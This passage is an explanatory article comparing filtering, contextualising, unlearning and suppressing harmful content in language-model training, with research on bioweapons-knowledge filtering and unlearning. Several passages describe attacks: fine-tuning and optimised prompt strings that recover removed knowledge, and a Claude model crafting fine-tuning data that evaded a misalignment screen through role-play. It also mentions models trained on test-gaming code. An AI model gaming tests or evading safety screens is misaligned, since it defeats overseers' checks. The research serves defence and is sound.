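# Should AI models forget harmful content or keep it with context and correction?

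## What it means for a model to hold harmful content

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. A model learns to do this from its training data, a vast collection of text from across the internet. The collection includes a good deal of harmful content, meaning text or images whose reproduction can hurt someone. This content may be abuse, dangerous know-how, denial and falsehood, private facts, or examples of bad conduct. Developers can keep it out of the training data, try to remove its effects afterwards, stop the finished model from showing it, or keep it and attach an explanation of what is wrong with it.

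Before ChatGPT was released, *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), a study of abusive output from early language models, asked whether a model can ever fully "forget" the toxic text in its training data. Forgetting is a metaphor, and how well it fits depends on what training leaves in the model.

### What training leaves behind

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts, divides AI development into stages. Developers first collect text and clean it, removing duplicates and often some harmful material. Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, then uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The model receives part of a document and predicts what follows, and an algorithm adjusts the model when the prediction is wrong. This produces a base model. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant and teaches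 it what to refuse. Much of post-training is fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Finally, developers build the model into a product with a chat window and often separate filters that block harmful requests or answers.

A base model can continue any kind of document. Given the first half of a quarrel on a web forum, it supplies a plausible second half, including the insults. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) point out in *The Persona Selection Model* that predicting such a discussion well requires simulating the people in it, including their goals, writing styles and dispositions. On their account, post-training selects and refines one character, the helpful assistant, from the many that a base model can simulate. They are unsure how complete this account is, but if it is roughly right, the model can still simulate the unpleasant forum user after post-training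 has made the assistant its usual character.

A model stores what it learns in its parameters, which are numbers, adjusted during training, that set how strongly each small processing unit affects the next. The parameters are far too small to hold all the training documents. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) cites a model whose 8 billion parameters take up about 32 gigabytes on disk, while its training text takes up about 7 terabytes, more than two hundred times as much. The parameters mostly hold regularities, such as how words go together, how arguments run and which facts recur.

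Models retain part of their training text almost word for word, but it is hard to tell which part from the output alone. A model can correctly answer a sum that appeared nowhere in its training data because it has learned to add. Morris and colleagues therefore define memorisation through compression. They compare the length of the shortest code for a text when using a reference model that captures the general patterns of language with the length when the trained model is available as well. The reduction in length is what the trained model has memorised about that text, and everything else counts as generalisation.

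This is why nobody can delete a document from a model as they would from a database. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) explain that a database entry has a location, so an administrator can erase it. With a model, the surest method is to remove the document from the training data and train a new model from scratch. Researchers often call this the "gold standard", but it is usually too expensive for large models. It also removes only text that someone can identify, and not what Bogen and colleagues call latent information, the patterns a model has picked up across many documents. A model may still produce a phone number after every page containing it has been removed, because it has learned from other numbers what phone numbers look like.

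### Knowing, recognising and reproducing

The claim that a model "holds" harmful content conflates three abilities: knowledge, recognition and reproduction. A model knows that mixing two common cleaning products gives off a poisonous gas if it can state this correctly, as it should when a parent asks which bottles to store apart. Recognition is the ability to tell that a text or request is harmful, for example by identifying which of a hundred questions about cleaning comes from somebody who wants to gas a flatmate. Reproduction means producing the harmful content or acting as it describes, such as writing that person a plan for the gassing.

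Content moderators show that people can recognise abuse without tending to reproduce it. A tendency here is a disposition to behave in some way (papers often say "propensity"), while knowledge is precise information that a model can state. According to *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, moderators review posts that users or software have reported, often with 10 to 30 seconds for each decision and sometimes thousands of decisions in a shift. They have to catch coded meanings from several cultures. They recognise abuse all day without writing it, but they could write a racist post if they wanted to, so their example does not show that anyone can recognise abuse while being unable to produce it. Recognition without the ability to produce abuse is a more ambitious goal, which *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (Orgad,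 Wei and colleagues, 2026) names as the ideal for safety systems.

Recognising harmful content also takes more than spotting bad words. Philosophers distinguish using an expression from mentioning it, and *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) applies the distinction to online abuse. Someone who posts that a vaccine is a plot to alter DNA uses the claim, while someone who quotes the post to correct it mentions the claim, in many of the same words. Software that reacts to the words alone will remove the correction as well as the false claim. Even a model that recognises harm perfectly may still comply with a harmful request, since declining is a separate step. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* locates recognition and refusal in different parts of a model's internal activity.

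Researchers measure each ability differently. For reproduction, they usually report the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests in a test that a model complies with. Some tests make the requests plainly and others disguise them to get around refusals, so a rate means little without details of the test. A model may also have a low rate either because it lacks the knowledge or because it refuses to give it. Fine-tuning can help distinguish these cases, because if a little further training brings the content back, the parameters probably already held it.

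To test whether a model recognizes harmful content, researchers often use a probe, a simple classifier trained to detect a concept in the model's internal activity. In the version that *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) describes, researchers train only the probe and leave the model unchanged. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. Probes can also respond to tone, and *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) warns that they often flag harmless prompts that merely sound harmful.

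### The four options, by stage

The options differ first of all in when they act.

| Option | Stage | What developers do | What the model still holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Before pretraining | Remove documents from the training data | Whatever it can infer from the remaining documents |
| Keeping with context | Before pretraining, or during fine-tuning | Leave the material in, with something added or with new wording | The facts and, if all goes well, the explanation |
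| Unlearning | After training | Change the parameters so that the model behaves as if it had never seen certain data | Ideally, nothing that came only from those data |
| Suppression | Post-training and the finished product | Train the model to refuse, or block requests and answers with a filter | Everything it held before |

Developers have to choose the early options before they have seen how the model behaves, and correcting a mistake may mean repeating the most expensive stage of training. A filter on a finished product is easier to change. Developers can also combine options. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) score web pages for harmfulness and then use filtering, labels and rewriting together. Later experiments have directly compared filtering with rewriting.

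The line between unlearning and suppression is less firm than it looks in the table. Both can leave a model that doesn't answer a given question. Bogen and colleagues argue that most methods called unlearning in generative AI only make certain outputs less likely, so they are really suppression. The difference may not matter much in everyday use, but it matters a great deal when someone tries to recover the content or a law requires the data itself to be removed.

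A filter that blocks pictures of Spider-Man, an example from Bogen and colleagues, has to be able to identify Spider-Man. Even if developers removed every trace of the character from the model, they would still need to keep some representation of him in the surrounding system.

### Four things that people call context

Keeping harmful content "with context" can mean adding any of at least four different things, which give a model different amounts to learn from.

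A label gives the model the least context. Maini and colleagues insert a harm tag, a special token that marks a passage in the training text as potentially unsafe, without changing the passage's wording. The tag doesn't explain what is wrong with the passage, but it is useful later, when developers can steer the model away from continuations in which the tag would be likely to appear.

A frame states a purpose for the content a model is trained on. Wichers and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, train models on examples of bad conduct, such as code that cheats by passing only the test supplied with the task. Before training, they change the request in each example so that it asks for exactly that kind of code. The model receives no such instruction in ordinary use. Marks and colleagues explain that when a user has asked for bad code, supplying it is evidence of following instructions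 rather than malice. The frame thus changes what the example implies about the assistant, but the bad conduct remains in the training data. Tan and colleagues (2025), in a second paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, therefore distinguish the technique from unlearning, since the framed knowledge or tendency may still "leak" into the model.

A rebuttal answers the harmful text and, unlike a label, gives reasons. Gligorić and colleagues work with pairs of harmful text and rebuttal, such as a hateful statement about Jews and money and a reply that traces the idea to medieval stereotypes. A rebuttal needs something false or unfair to argue against, and it usually repeats part of what it attacks.

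The last kind is a full rewrite, or recontextualisation, which removes the harmful wording, keeps the facts and explains the harm. Maini and colleagues give the example of a page from an online picture gallery, with a caption for a souvenir postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. A language model turned it into a conversation in which a child asks about the picture and a parent explains lynching and racism. The rewrite adds a moral setting that the caption lacks, but the passage that Maini and colleagues print leaves out Duluth and 1920, and calls the killers "some people" who did "very hurtful things". One could fairly object that the original was already a historical record and that the rewrite is less informative.

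### Three documents

Suppose that a developer's web crawl brings in the following three documents, all of them harmful in some sense.

The first example is a racist forum thread whose users trade slurs, invented statistics and jokes in a code that outsiders would miss. The thread is nearly worthless as a source of facts, but it has some value as a specimen because a model has to understand the code to help moderators or historians. Removing this one thread would also achieve little while thousands of similar pages remain, since the racism is a pattern across all of them. Both considerations favour keeping it with context, and it contains plenty that a rebuttal or a frame could address. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) challenges the common practice of leaving such text out and argues that developers should test whether removal helps instead of assuming that it does. The risk of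 keeping the thread is that, to predict it during pretraining, a model has to simulate the people who wrote it and may acquire their tendencies along with their vocabulary.

The second document is a technical text on a dangerous pathogen that a specialist could use for defence or attack. Everything in it may be true, which would leave nothing to rebut, and a label or warning leaves the method as usable as before. Rewriting the text to remove the method would amount to filtering. Because the harm lies in precise knowledge, the case for filtering before pretraining looks strong. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) starts from the hypothesis that an attacker will have far more trouble drawing dangerous knowledge out of a model that never learned it. The paper is chiefly concerned with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and alter, and which no developer can recall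 after release. However, filtering could also remove useful biology that the same pages teach.

The third is an old news item about a private person's debts. It was accurate when the newspaper printed it, but the person has long since paid. The item harms one living person each time somebody types the name and receives the story, but it doesn't attack a group or help anyone build a weapon. Adding an explanation would not help, because it would repeat the name and the debt, and a model loses almost nothing if it is never trained on the item. This favours removing the item, or at least having the model stay silent about it when someone asks about that person. In the European Union, Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation also gives people a right, with exceptions, to have companies erase their personal data, though how that right applies to trained models remains in dispute.

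Removal may not be enough even in this simple case. Bogen and colleagues describe how a model trained without one person's records could still produce a sensitive statement about that person by combining what it learned about similar people with details in the user's question. A filter could catch the answer if its operator keeps the person's name on file.

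## Leaving harmful content out of the training data

Of the three documents, the pathogen text is the strongest candidate for filtering, and one of the most detailed public tests of filtering deals with texts of that kind. O'Brien and colleagues, from the research group EleutherAI, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the University of Oxford, trained language models from scratch, some on a full collection of text and others on the same collection without documents relevant to biological weapons. They then measured what the filtered models had failed to learn and how hard it was to teach them that material afterwards.

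### How the filter works

The main collection held about 410 million web documents. A smaller one, used in a final stage of training, combined web pages with scientific papers, encyclopaedia articles and practice questions. Running a good classifier over all of this text would have taken a lot of computing power, so O'Brien and colleagues began by screening it with a list of words.

To make the list, the researchers had a language model go through 15,231 papers that experts had marked as relevant to biological threats and pick out scientific terms that rarely occur in ordinary text. They kept 6,178 terms, including "filoviruses" and "bioinformatics". The software flagged any document containing at least two of these terms, which was 8.42% of the main collection and 9.36% of the smaller one. All other documents went into training without further checks.

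A classifier, itself a small language model, then read the flagged documents and estimated how likely each was to contain threat-related knowledge. The researchers had trained it on about 198,000 labelled examples. Some of these were papers that a language model had rewritten as lectures, articles or exams, since dangerous knowledge also appears outside journals. The researchers preferred removing too much to removing too little, so they removed a document if the classifier gave any part of it more than about a 1% chance of containing such knowledge. Even so, the classifier cleared almost half of the flagged documents in the smaller collection.

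The main comparison used two filters. The strict filter removed every flagged document without using the classifier. The milder filter did the same in the main collection but used the classifier in the smaller one. It replaced the documents removed from the smaller collection with others that the classifier had cleared, so that the model would see about as much science as before. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The researchers also tried running both steps on all the data, which added only 0.83% to the computation.

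### What the filtered models had not learned

O'Brien and colleagues tested models with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of weapons-related biology that is fairly harmless in itself, because asking for real weapons instructions would be hazardous. Random guessing among the four options scores 25%, but always picking the longest answer scores 46%. The researchers therefore dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also ran a version in which the model never sees the options together, and the researchers calculate which answer it rates as most probable.

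| Model | Dangerous biology, options visible | Dangerous biology, options hidden | General knowledge (MMLU) | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Strict filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Milder filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |

The filtered models did about as well as guessing when the answer options were hidden, but scored 9 or 10 points above guessing when the options were shown, roughly half of the unfiltered model's lead. Some of that may come from clues left in the test after it was cleaned up, and some from real knowledge. The filtered models' lower scores are not explained by a lack of practice with multiple-choice questions, since extra training on nearly 100,000 multiple-choice documents raised the scores of a filtered model and the unfiltered one by about two points each.

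Filtering barely reduced general ability. The strict filter lowered the score on MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects from law to virology, by 1.7 points, and the milder filter lowered it by almost nothing. But the unfiltered model had little dangerous knowledge to remove. It scored 53% on the full WMDP-Bio test, where public models of roughly similar size scored between 61% and 72%. It was also small by current standards. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an open-weight model trained on 23.8 trillion tokens, more than forty times as many as this model. It is an open question whether a model on that scale would piece the missing knowledge together from the remaining documents.

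Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, ran a similar experiment and got a smaller effect. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The model's score on dangerous questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant loss on harmless tests. Guessing would score 25%, so the model started only 8.7 percentage points above chance. Filtering removed a third of that lead, which they describe as a 33% reduction.

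### Teaching a filtered model what it missed

A safeguard in an open-weight model has to withstand people who retrain the model. Most safeguards that developers add after pretraining fail within a few hundred steps (small parameter adjustments) of fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of threat-related papers, and report more than ten times the resistance of the best post-training safeguards. They also found that fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopaedia text, which had nothing to do with dangerous biology, quickly undid the post-training safeguards. The filtered models' scores did not change, presumably because there was little hidden knowledge to recover.

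The attack took about 17 hours on two chips, and a determined attacker could easily use more computing power. O'Brien and colleagues accept this but argue that finding suitable text may be a bigger obstacle. WMDP-Bio is a fairly harmless stand-in for dangerous text, and the family of datasets and tests it belongs to cost over $200,000 to make. Genuinely dangerous text might be harder to assemble.

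An experiment on protein language models is less encouraging. These models learn from the sequences of building blocks in proteins, much as a chatbot's model learns from text, and biologists use them to predict, for example, the effect of a mutation. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of one family of these models. The models performed worse on viral proteins, especially those from viruses that infect humans, and about as well as before on other proteins. Strict filtering also worked better in larger models. But fine-tuning on sequences from the removed virus families restored the lost performance, and the computing for even the largest models cost only about $80.

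The attacker in that experiment had the right sequences, which fits the argument that data is the real obstacle. But access to data can't be the whole explanation, because the attack on the filtered language models also used the right papers. Protein models may relearn faster, or a multiple-choice test may miss some of what a language model learns when retrained. The disagreement matters in practice because developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify releasing a model's parameters openly, according to AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026).

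### Information in the prompt, and false information in training

Filtering the training data removes knowledge from a model, but the model can still use that knowledge when it appears in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of threat-related papers, then asked models the questions with and without the abstract in the prompt. When given the abstract, the filtered models answered well, as did the unfiltered ones. A model that can search the web could therefore find and use much of what the filter removed.

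The researchers reply that a person with the same search engine could find the page without the model's help. That is less reassuring if the model can explain a paper its user couldn't follow. The experiment doesn't settle whether a filtered model could do this, because the questions were meant to be trivial for a non-expert with the abstract and so tested lookup more than understanding. Adding a post-training safeguard stopped the filtered models from using the abstract, but no combination of defences worked when someone both fine-tuned the model and supplied an abstract.

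This limitation can be useful when a model stays on its developer's servers. The developer could keep the dangerous material in a separate database and let the model consult it only when working for vetted users, such as vaccine researchers.

The same researchers also tried to give the models false beliefs. They had Claude write two versions of the threat-related papers, one with errors that a non-expert would not notice and another with drastic changes, and mixed the results into the final stage of training. This worked no better than filtering alone, and often raised the models' scores on dangerous biology. False documents can't teach true facts, so O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the models became familiar enough with the vocabulary to guess better. They also suspect that the errors, invented separately for each document, did not form a coherent false belief.

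### What filters remove by mistake

On a labelled test set, the word list caught 98% of the threat-related documents. But only 58% of the documents it flagged were threat-related, and that figure fell to 44% when the test set included ordinary web pages. O'Brien and colleagues did not measure errors on the real training data, but they print a random sample of what the milder filter removed. It is an odd mix that includes a report on oil prices during the Omicron wave of Covid-19, an encyclopaedia entry on a college basketball tournament that the pandemic cut short, and a programmer's question about making software harder to reverse-engineer. The filter also removed a request to translate some sentences about drought monitoring into French, perhaps because the classifier was trained only on English.

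The same sample includes a review of whether infections cause Crohn's disease, which is a more serious loss than the text about the basketball tournament. Leaving such papers out would hardly change scores on general tests, because so few of the questions depend on them.

A filter's accuracy on a test set can also be a poor guide to how well it works on real training data. Chen and colleagues compared six ways of spotting dangerous text. A large model following written rules did best on artificial test documents. But when they used it as a second check on real training data, the model trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on dangerous questions than one trained with no filtering. They think this happened because the real documents differed too much from the artificial ones.

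Removing smaller pieces of text might do less damage. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that filtering single tokens reduces unwanted abilities as much as filtering whole documents does, and harms wanted abilities less. In principle, a filter could then remove a few words about the virus from the oil report and leave the prices in.

Young (2026), in *If It's Nice, Do It Twice*, proposes that developers train a model on filtered data, use that model to filter the data again, and repeat the process. If every pass removes a fraction *p* of the harmful documents still present, then (1 − *p*)ⁿ of the original harmful documents remain after *n* passes, so two passes that each remove 80% would leave 4%. Young has not run the experiment, and the formula assumes that each new model catches documents the previous one missed. If successive models miss the same documents,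 those documents will remain after every pass.

### Toxic pages and pages about toxic things

Developers can filter out weapons biology by subject, but abuse and hatred are harder to separate from writing about them, because the pages that condemn them use the same words. O'Brien and colleagues also suspect that filtering is better suited to removing precise knowledge than tendencies. Filtering toxic text has sometimes made models easier to trick into giving harmful answers.

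*Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala et al., 2025) divides web pages into safe, toxic and "topical". Toxic pages promote harm, for instance by romanticising suicide, while topical pages discuss it, as a suicide prevention guide does. In large web collections, 2.1% to 4.1% of pages were toxic and 3.4% to 10.6% were topical. These figures depend on a language model's labels, but they suggest that the web has more discussion of harm than promotion of it. If so, a filter that removes pages based on subject alone would mostly remove discussion.

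Their own classifier did better than that. Overall, 88% of the pages it called toxic were toxic by the labels, and it found 81% of the toxic pages. For hate and violence, those figures dropped to 59% and 44%. Most of its false alarms were pages that reported a hateful statement or a violent incident without endorsing it, such as news stories. A model trained without those pages misses some of the clearest examples of how people describe a harm without committing it.

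### Whose names disappear

Filters also remove mentions of some groups of people more often than others. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) tested seven filters on samples of web pages, each sample containing about 128,000 mentions of people listed in the public database Wikidata. The study grouped these people by gender and by origin, either Western or "post-colonial", a category that also includes minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans.

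Five of the filters use word lists or classifiers to target harmful language. Four of these removed a larger share of the mentions of Western women than of any other group, and the fifth removed the largest share from post-colonial women. A common list of obscene words removed 4.2% of the mentions of Western women and 2.3% of those of Western men. A hate-speech classifier removed 0.9% of the mentions of Western women and 0.3% of those of Western men.

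These are small shares, and pornography explains part of the difference. Pornographic actor was the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions the filters removed, but it was not among the five most common in the samples as a whole. Removing many of those pages is defensible, but a developer who adds nothing in their place makes women scarcer in a collection where men already far outnumber them. The study covers only people well known enough to be in Wikidata, so it does not show what happens to pages about ordinary women, or about women as a group.

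The choice of filter also determines what counts as harm. The obscenity list mostly matched words such as "sex" and "nude". The most frequent matches on a second list, compiled from hate speech, included "slave" and "married to", so a sentence from a history of slavery could count as hateful. The classifiers' results also differed, with the profanity classifier flagging only about 36% of the sentences that the hate-speech classifier flagged.

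Some developers filter for quality instead, keeping pages that resemble Wikipedia or pages popular on the forum site Reddit. In the experiment, this removed far more text than a harm filter did and was a poor substitute for one. The Wikipedia filter discarded 15% of sentences but kept about nine in ten of those that other filters had flagged as harmful.

### Harmful data that looks harmless

Some documents are dangerous only in combination. Young gives the example of a chemistry textbook, a hardware catalogue and a logistics tutorial, which might each pass review but together help someone make a dangerous substance. Repeated filtering could make this danger harder to notice, because the documents that remain are the ones that look innocent on their own.

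Training text can also teach bad conduct without openly displaying it. Emergent misalignment is broad bad behaviour that appears after a model is trained on a narrow set of bad examples, and developers screen training data partly to prevent it. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such a screen could fail. The researchers had a Claude model write data meant to misalign a small research model, and let it practise against a screen similar to those Anthropic uses in production. Given enough attempts, the Claude model succeeded, mostly by hiding the bad behaviour in fiction and role-play.

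The test deliberately favoured the attacker, since most attackers could not practise against a company's own screen, and Anthropic also uses other defences. The data was also for fine-tuning, so the result does not show how much text of this kind occurs in a web crawl. But a pretraining filter has the same basic limitation, because it selects documents by what they look like, and the harm depends on what a model learns from them.

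### What developers disclose

By August 2025, several large AI companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, had mentioned filtering harmful content from pretraining data. O'Brien and colleagues found that none gave precise details of what they had removed, how much they had removed, or how they had checked the result.

OpenAI gave a typical account in the document accompanying its open-weight model of summer 2025, which said the company had filtered out harmful content, especially hazardous knowledge about biosecurity (quoted in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons*, 2025). Stella Biderman, who had the original idea for the experiment on dangerous biology, told Fortune that AI companies "are incredibly secretive" about pretraining, which she attributed to competition and worries about copyright. Few others can afford to do the research in public; the training runs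 for that experiment came under a computing contract worth $476,000.

Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports and found that some earlier developers had published their filters and datasets, while most of the recent reports describe filtering in only a sentence or two. Google's report on its Gemma models, for example, mentions only heuristics and classifiers that remove "harmful or low-quality content". Stranisci and Hardmeier found no mention of filtering for harm in the reports on DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-2, which may mean that the companies did none or chose not to discuss it. One exception is Dolma, an open training dataset whose makers published their filtering tools and checked how their toxicity classifier treats different English dialects.

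Anthropic has published more about filtering than most developers. Its experiment by Chen and colleagues compares classifiers and shows how the choice of threshold affects the tradeoff between safety and usefulness. But Anthropic does not state what share of the data the filter removed, or whether any released Claude model was trained on filtered data. Reflection AI's 2026 report on Beam covers web data and safety training separately, but the safety result in its summary is that the model refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests. A refusal rate cannot show whether filtering kept dangerous knowledge out of the model's parameters.

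## Removing harmful content after training

Filtering can only remove what developers know about before training. They often find problems later, when someone complains about a false accusation or a tester gets dangerous instructions out of the model. Unlearning is meant for these cases.

### Exact and approximate unlearning

Exact unlearning produces a model equivalent to one trained from scratch without the unwanted data. Training is partly random, so two runs on the same data give slightly different models. *Machine Unlearning in 2024* (Liu, 2024) therefore defines equivalence statistically: unlearning must produce each possible model with the same probability as retraining would.

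Retraining meets this standard by definition. A method called SISA splits the training data into *N* parts, trains a separate model on each and combines their answers. To remove a document, the developer retrains only the model that saw it, which takes roughly 1/*N* of the computation needed to retrain everything. The other models never saw the document, so the procedure guarantees its removal. However, large language models gain much of their ability from learning from all the data together, and many small models would probably be worse than one big one. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) proposes removable parameters to avoid this problem. A model with its Harry Potter parameters turned off matched a retrained model on questions about the books.

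Approximate unlearning adjusts the finished model's parameters until it behaves roughly like a model retrained without the harmful content. For large language models, this usually means further training, with no guarantee about what remains. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses a separate term, heuristic unlearning, for methods that aim only to make the model refuse to produce the content, which is close to suppression.

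Approximate methods also lack a clear target, since nobody has the retrained model to compare with. Liu asks how a model should describe Joe Biden, if not as a politician. A retrained model might answer "I don't know", or it might confidently call him a footballer.

### Forgetting one thing and keeping the rest

Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, compared twelve approximate methods. Most methods of this kind try to make the following sum as small as possible:

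Forget(θ; F) + λ × Retain(θ; R)

θ is the model's parameters, which the method may change. F is the forget set, the texts to remove, and R is the retain set, a sample of what the model should still handle well. The forget term is small when the model does badly on F, and the retain term is small when it does well on R. The developers choose the weight λ, which sets how much retaining counts relative to forgetting.

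In *Learning to Unlearn, Failing to Forget?*, Aslam, Khosrowi and Nagshi (2025) imagine a man named Dorian. Anonymous forum posts falsely accused him of fraud, and a model trained on them repeats the accusation when someone types his name. The model has also learned that he is a skilled gardener, which he would like it to retain.

Suppose the model gives the accusation a probability of 80% and the sentence about gardening 90%. The forget term is the natural logarithm of the accusation's probability, and the retain term is minus the natural logarithm of the gardening sentence's probability. Both sentences depend on parameters that respond to Dorian's name, so making one less likely tends to make the other less likely too. The table compares three invented versions of the model. Under this method, the best version is the one with the lowest sum of the two terms.

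| Version | Accusation | Gardening | Sum, λ = 1 | Sum, λ = 5 | Sum, λ = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 80% | 90% | −0.12 | 0.30 | **1.88** |
| Mild change | 20% | 80% | −1.39 | **−0.49** | 2.85 |
| Harsh change | 1% | 10% | **−2.30** | 6.91 | 41.45 |

With λ at 1, the harsh change is the best choice, and it removes the gardening from the model along with the fraud. At 5, the mild change is best, but the accusation still has a probability of 20%. At 20, it is best to change nothing.

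Another flaw of the forget term in this example is that it keeps rewarding reductions in the accusation's probability, however low that probability already is. The logarithm of a probability falls without limit as the probability approaches zero, so a cut from 1% to 0.1% is rewarded as much as a cut from 10% to 1%.

### How the main methods work

The simplest method, gradient ascent, uses that forget term. Ordinary training adjusts the parameters to make a text more probable, and gradient ascent adjusts them to make it less probable. It often goes too far, and the model then produces nonsense. Adding a retain term helps, but the forget term still favors making the text even less probable.

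Preference-style methods adapt a technique that trains assistants on pairs of better and worse answers. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) treats the text to be forgotten as a worse answer without a better one to pair it with. Its forget term is (2/β) × ln(1 + *r*^β), averaged over the forget set, where *r* is the text's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the original. As *r* approaches zero, the term approaches its lower bound of zero. The reward for further forgetting therefore shrinks towards zero, and the setting β controls how soon.

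Other methods scramble the model's internal representations, the long lists of numbers it computes from text as it reads. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) trains the model so that texts in the forget set produce numbers close to a fixed random pattern, while other texts produce much the same numbers as before. The later parts of the model then receive little usable information when the forbidden subject comes up.

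Fan and colleagues also include methods that train a model to answer "I don't know", which are hard to tell apart from suppression. They tested all of these methods on an 8-billion-parameter model, using texts about dangerous biology as the forget set. Before unlearning, 70% of the model's free-text answers contained the correct fact. This fell to 2% with NPO, 16% with RMU and 24% with a preference method that rewards refusals.

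NPO looks best on those figures, but it damaged the model more. On one multiple-choice question, NPO and RMU both switched the model from the right answer to the same wrong one. When the researchers asked for an answer in words, the NPO model printed "@nate" over and over, and the RMU model wrote a meaningless sentence. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the NPO model scored 46% and the RMU model 60%. Fan and colleagues judged RMU the best compromise of the twelve, even though it left more of the dangerous knowledge in the model.

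For someone like Dorian, what replaces the forgotten claim also matters. In *RESTOR*, Rezaei, Chandu and colleagues (2025) trained a model on false statements about 50 subjects, such as the claim that Nelson Mandela was born in the United States, and then tried to make the model forget those statements. Gradient ascent removed the false answers but mostly failed to restore the correct ones, and it sometimes damaged the model's remaining knowledge. NPO restored the correct answers in most cases, especially those the model had originally given with high confidence.

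### Has the model lost the fact or stopped stating it?

A model that no longer states a fact may still have it in its parameters, and later training often brings it back. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) cites a 2024 evaluation that found recovery rates above 88%, and warns that harmless training for an unrelated purpose can also undo unlearning. A company that adapts an unlearned model for customer service could therefore restore the material by accident. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) compared models after training them again on the removed material. Those treated with common unlearning methods quickly regained it, while a retrained model resisted better, which suggests the common methods had not fully removed the material.

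Questions alone can sometimes recover information that a model was meant to unlearn. In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) used TOFU, a standard test, to teach a model biographies of invented authors, which it could not have seen elsewhere. They then applied four unlearning methods. Several scored above 0.91 on a measure of how closely the model behaves like one that never saw the forgotten biographies. But under adversarial questioning, between 72.8% and 84.3% of replies leaked forgotten information, compared with 87.5% before unlearning.

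Those figures are alarming but rough. This part of the test covered only 40 questions about two authors. Another model judged the replies, using a fairly low threshold, so partial answers could count as leaks. Its verdicts agreed with a human check in seven cases out of ten. The methods did work against people who were not trying to defeat them, as plain questions in seven other languages produced leaks only 2.95% of the time.

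Some of the information that survives unlearning is closely related to what was removed. According to *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), standard unlearning mainly suppresses the usual phrasing of an answer and leaves the key fact largely intact. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) points out that a model can also deduce a forgotten fact from others it still knows. For example, it can work out who someone's grandmother is if it knows who the person's mother is and who her mother is. The paper's proposed method removes enough of the supporting facts to prevent each such deduction, so it may also remove facts that are harmless in themselves.

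*A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (2026) found that many unlearning methods that passed single-question tests failed when a conversation included corrections or earlier exchanges. Stronger unlearning helped but made the answers worse. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that existing methods tend to be either reversible or destructive, with a narrow and unstable range in between.

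Feng and colleagues are more sceptical about the tests, because a test can supply the knowledge it is supposed to detect in the model. In one earlier evaluation, researchers placed an optimised string of 100 tokens before each question, and an unlearned model answered nearly 55% of about 1,300 biology questions correctly. Each answer is a choice among four options, or two bits of information, so the correct answers amount to about 1,430 bits. A string of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can carry about 1,500 bits, so in principle it could have contained the answers.

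That calculation gives only an upper limit. The researchers optimised the string on fewer than ten questions, so it is unlikely to have held the answers to all the others. Feng and colleagues' second experiment gives better evidence. A string of the same kind raised a model's score from 39.9% to 53.8%, although nobody had made that model forget anything. They found the string using a copy of the model that had been trained on the test itself. The string may have added information or helped the model use what it already knew, and the score doesn't show which.

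The answer format also affects the result. With the optimised string, an unlearned model scored 53.9% when it had to pick a letter, but only 26.3% when it had to write the answer, so researchers who each used only one format would disagree about whether the knowledge had come back. Feng and colleagues recommend testing several formats and reporting how much information the test itself could have supplied. These criticisms don't establish how much knowledge most methods remove, but they do mean that a developer's report that a model has stopped answering is not enough to show that the knowledge is gone.

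### When a user supplies the forgotten fact

Unlearning can also make a model worse at understanding the removed information when a user supplies it in the prompt. *Forget to Know, Remember to Use* (Peng, Afshar et al., 2025) gives the example of a model that has unlearned outdated tax rules so that it won't offer obsolete advice. A historian who pastes those rules into the prompt would still want the model to explain them.

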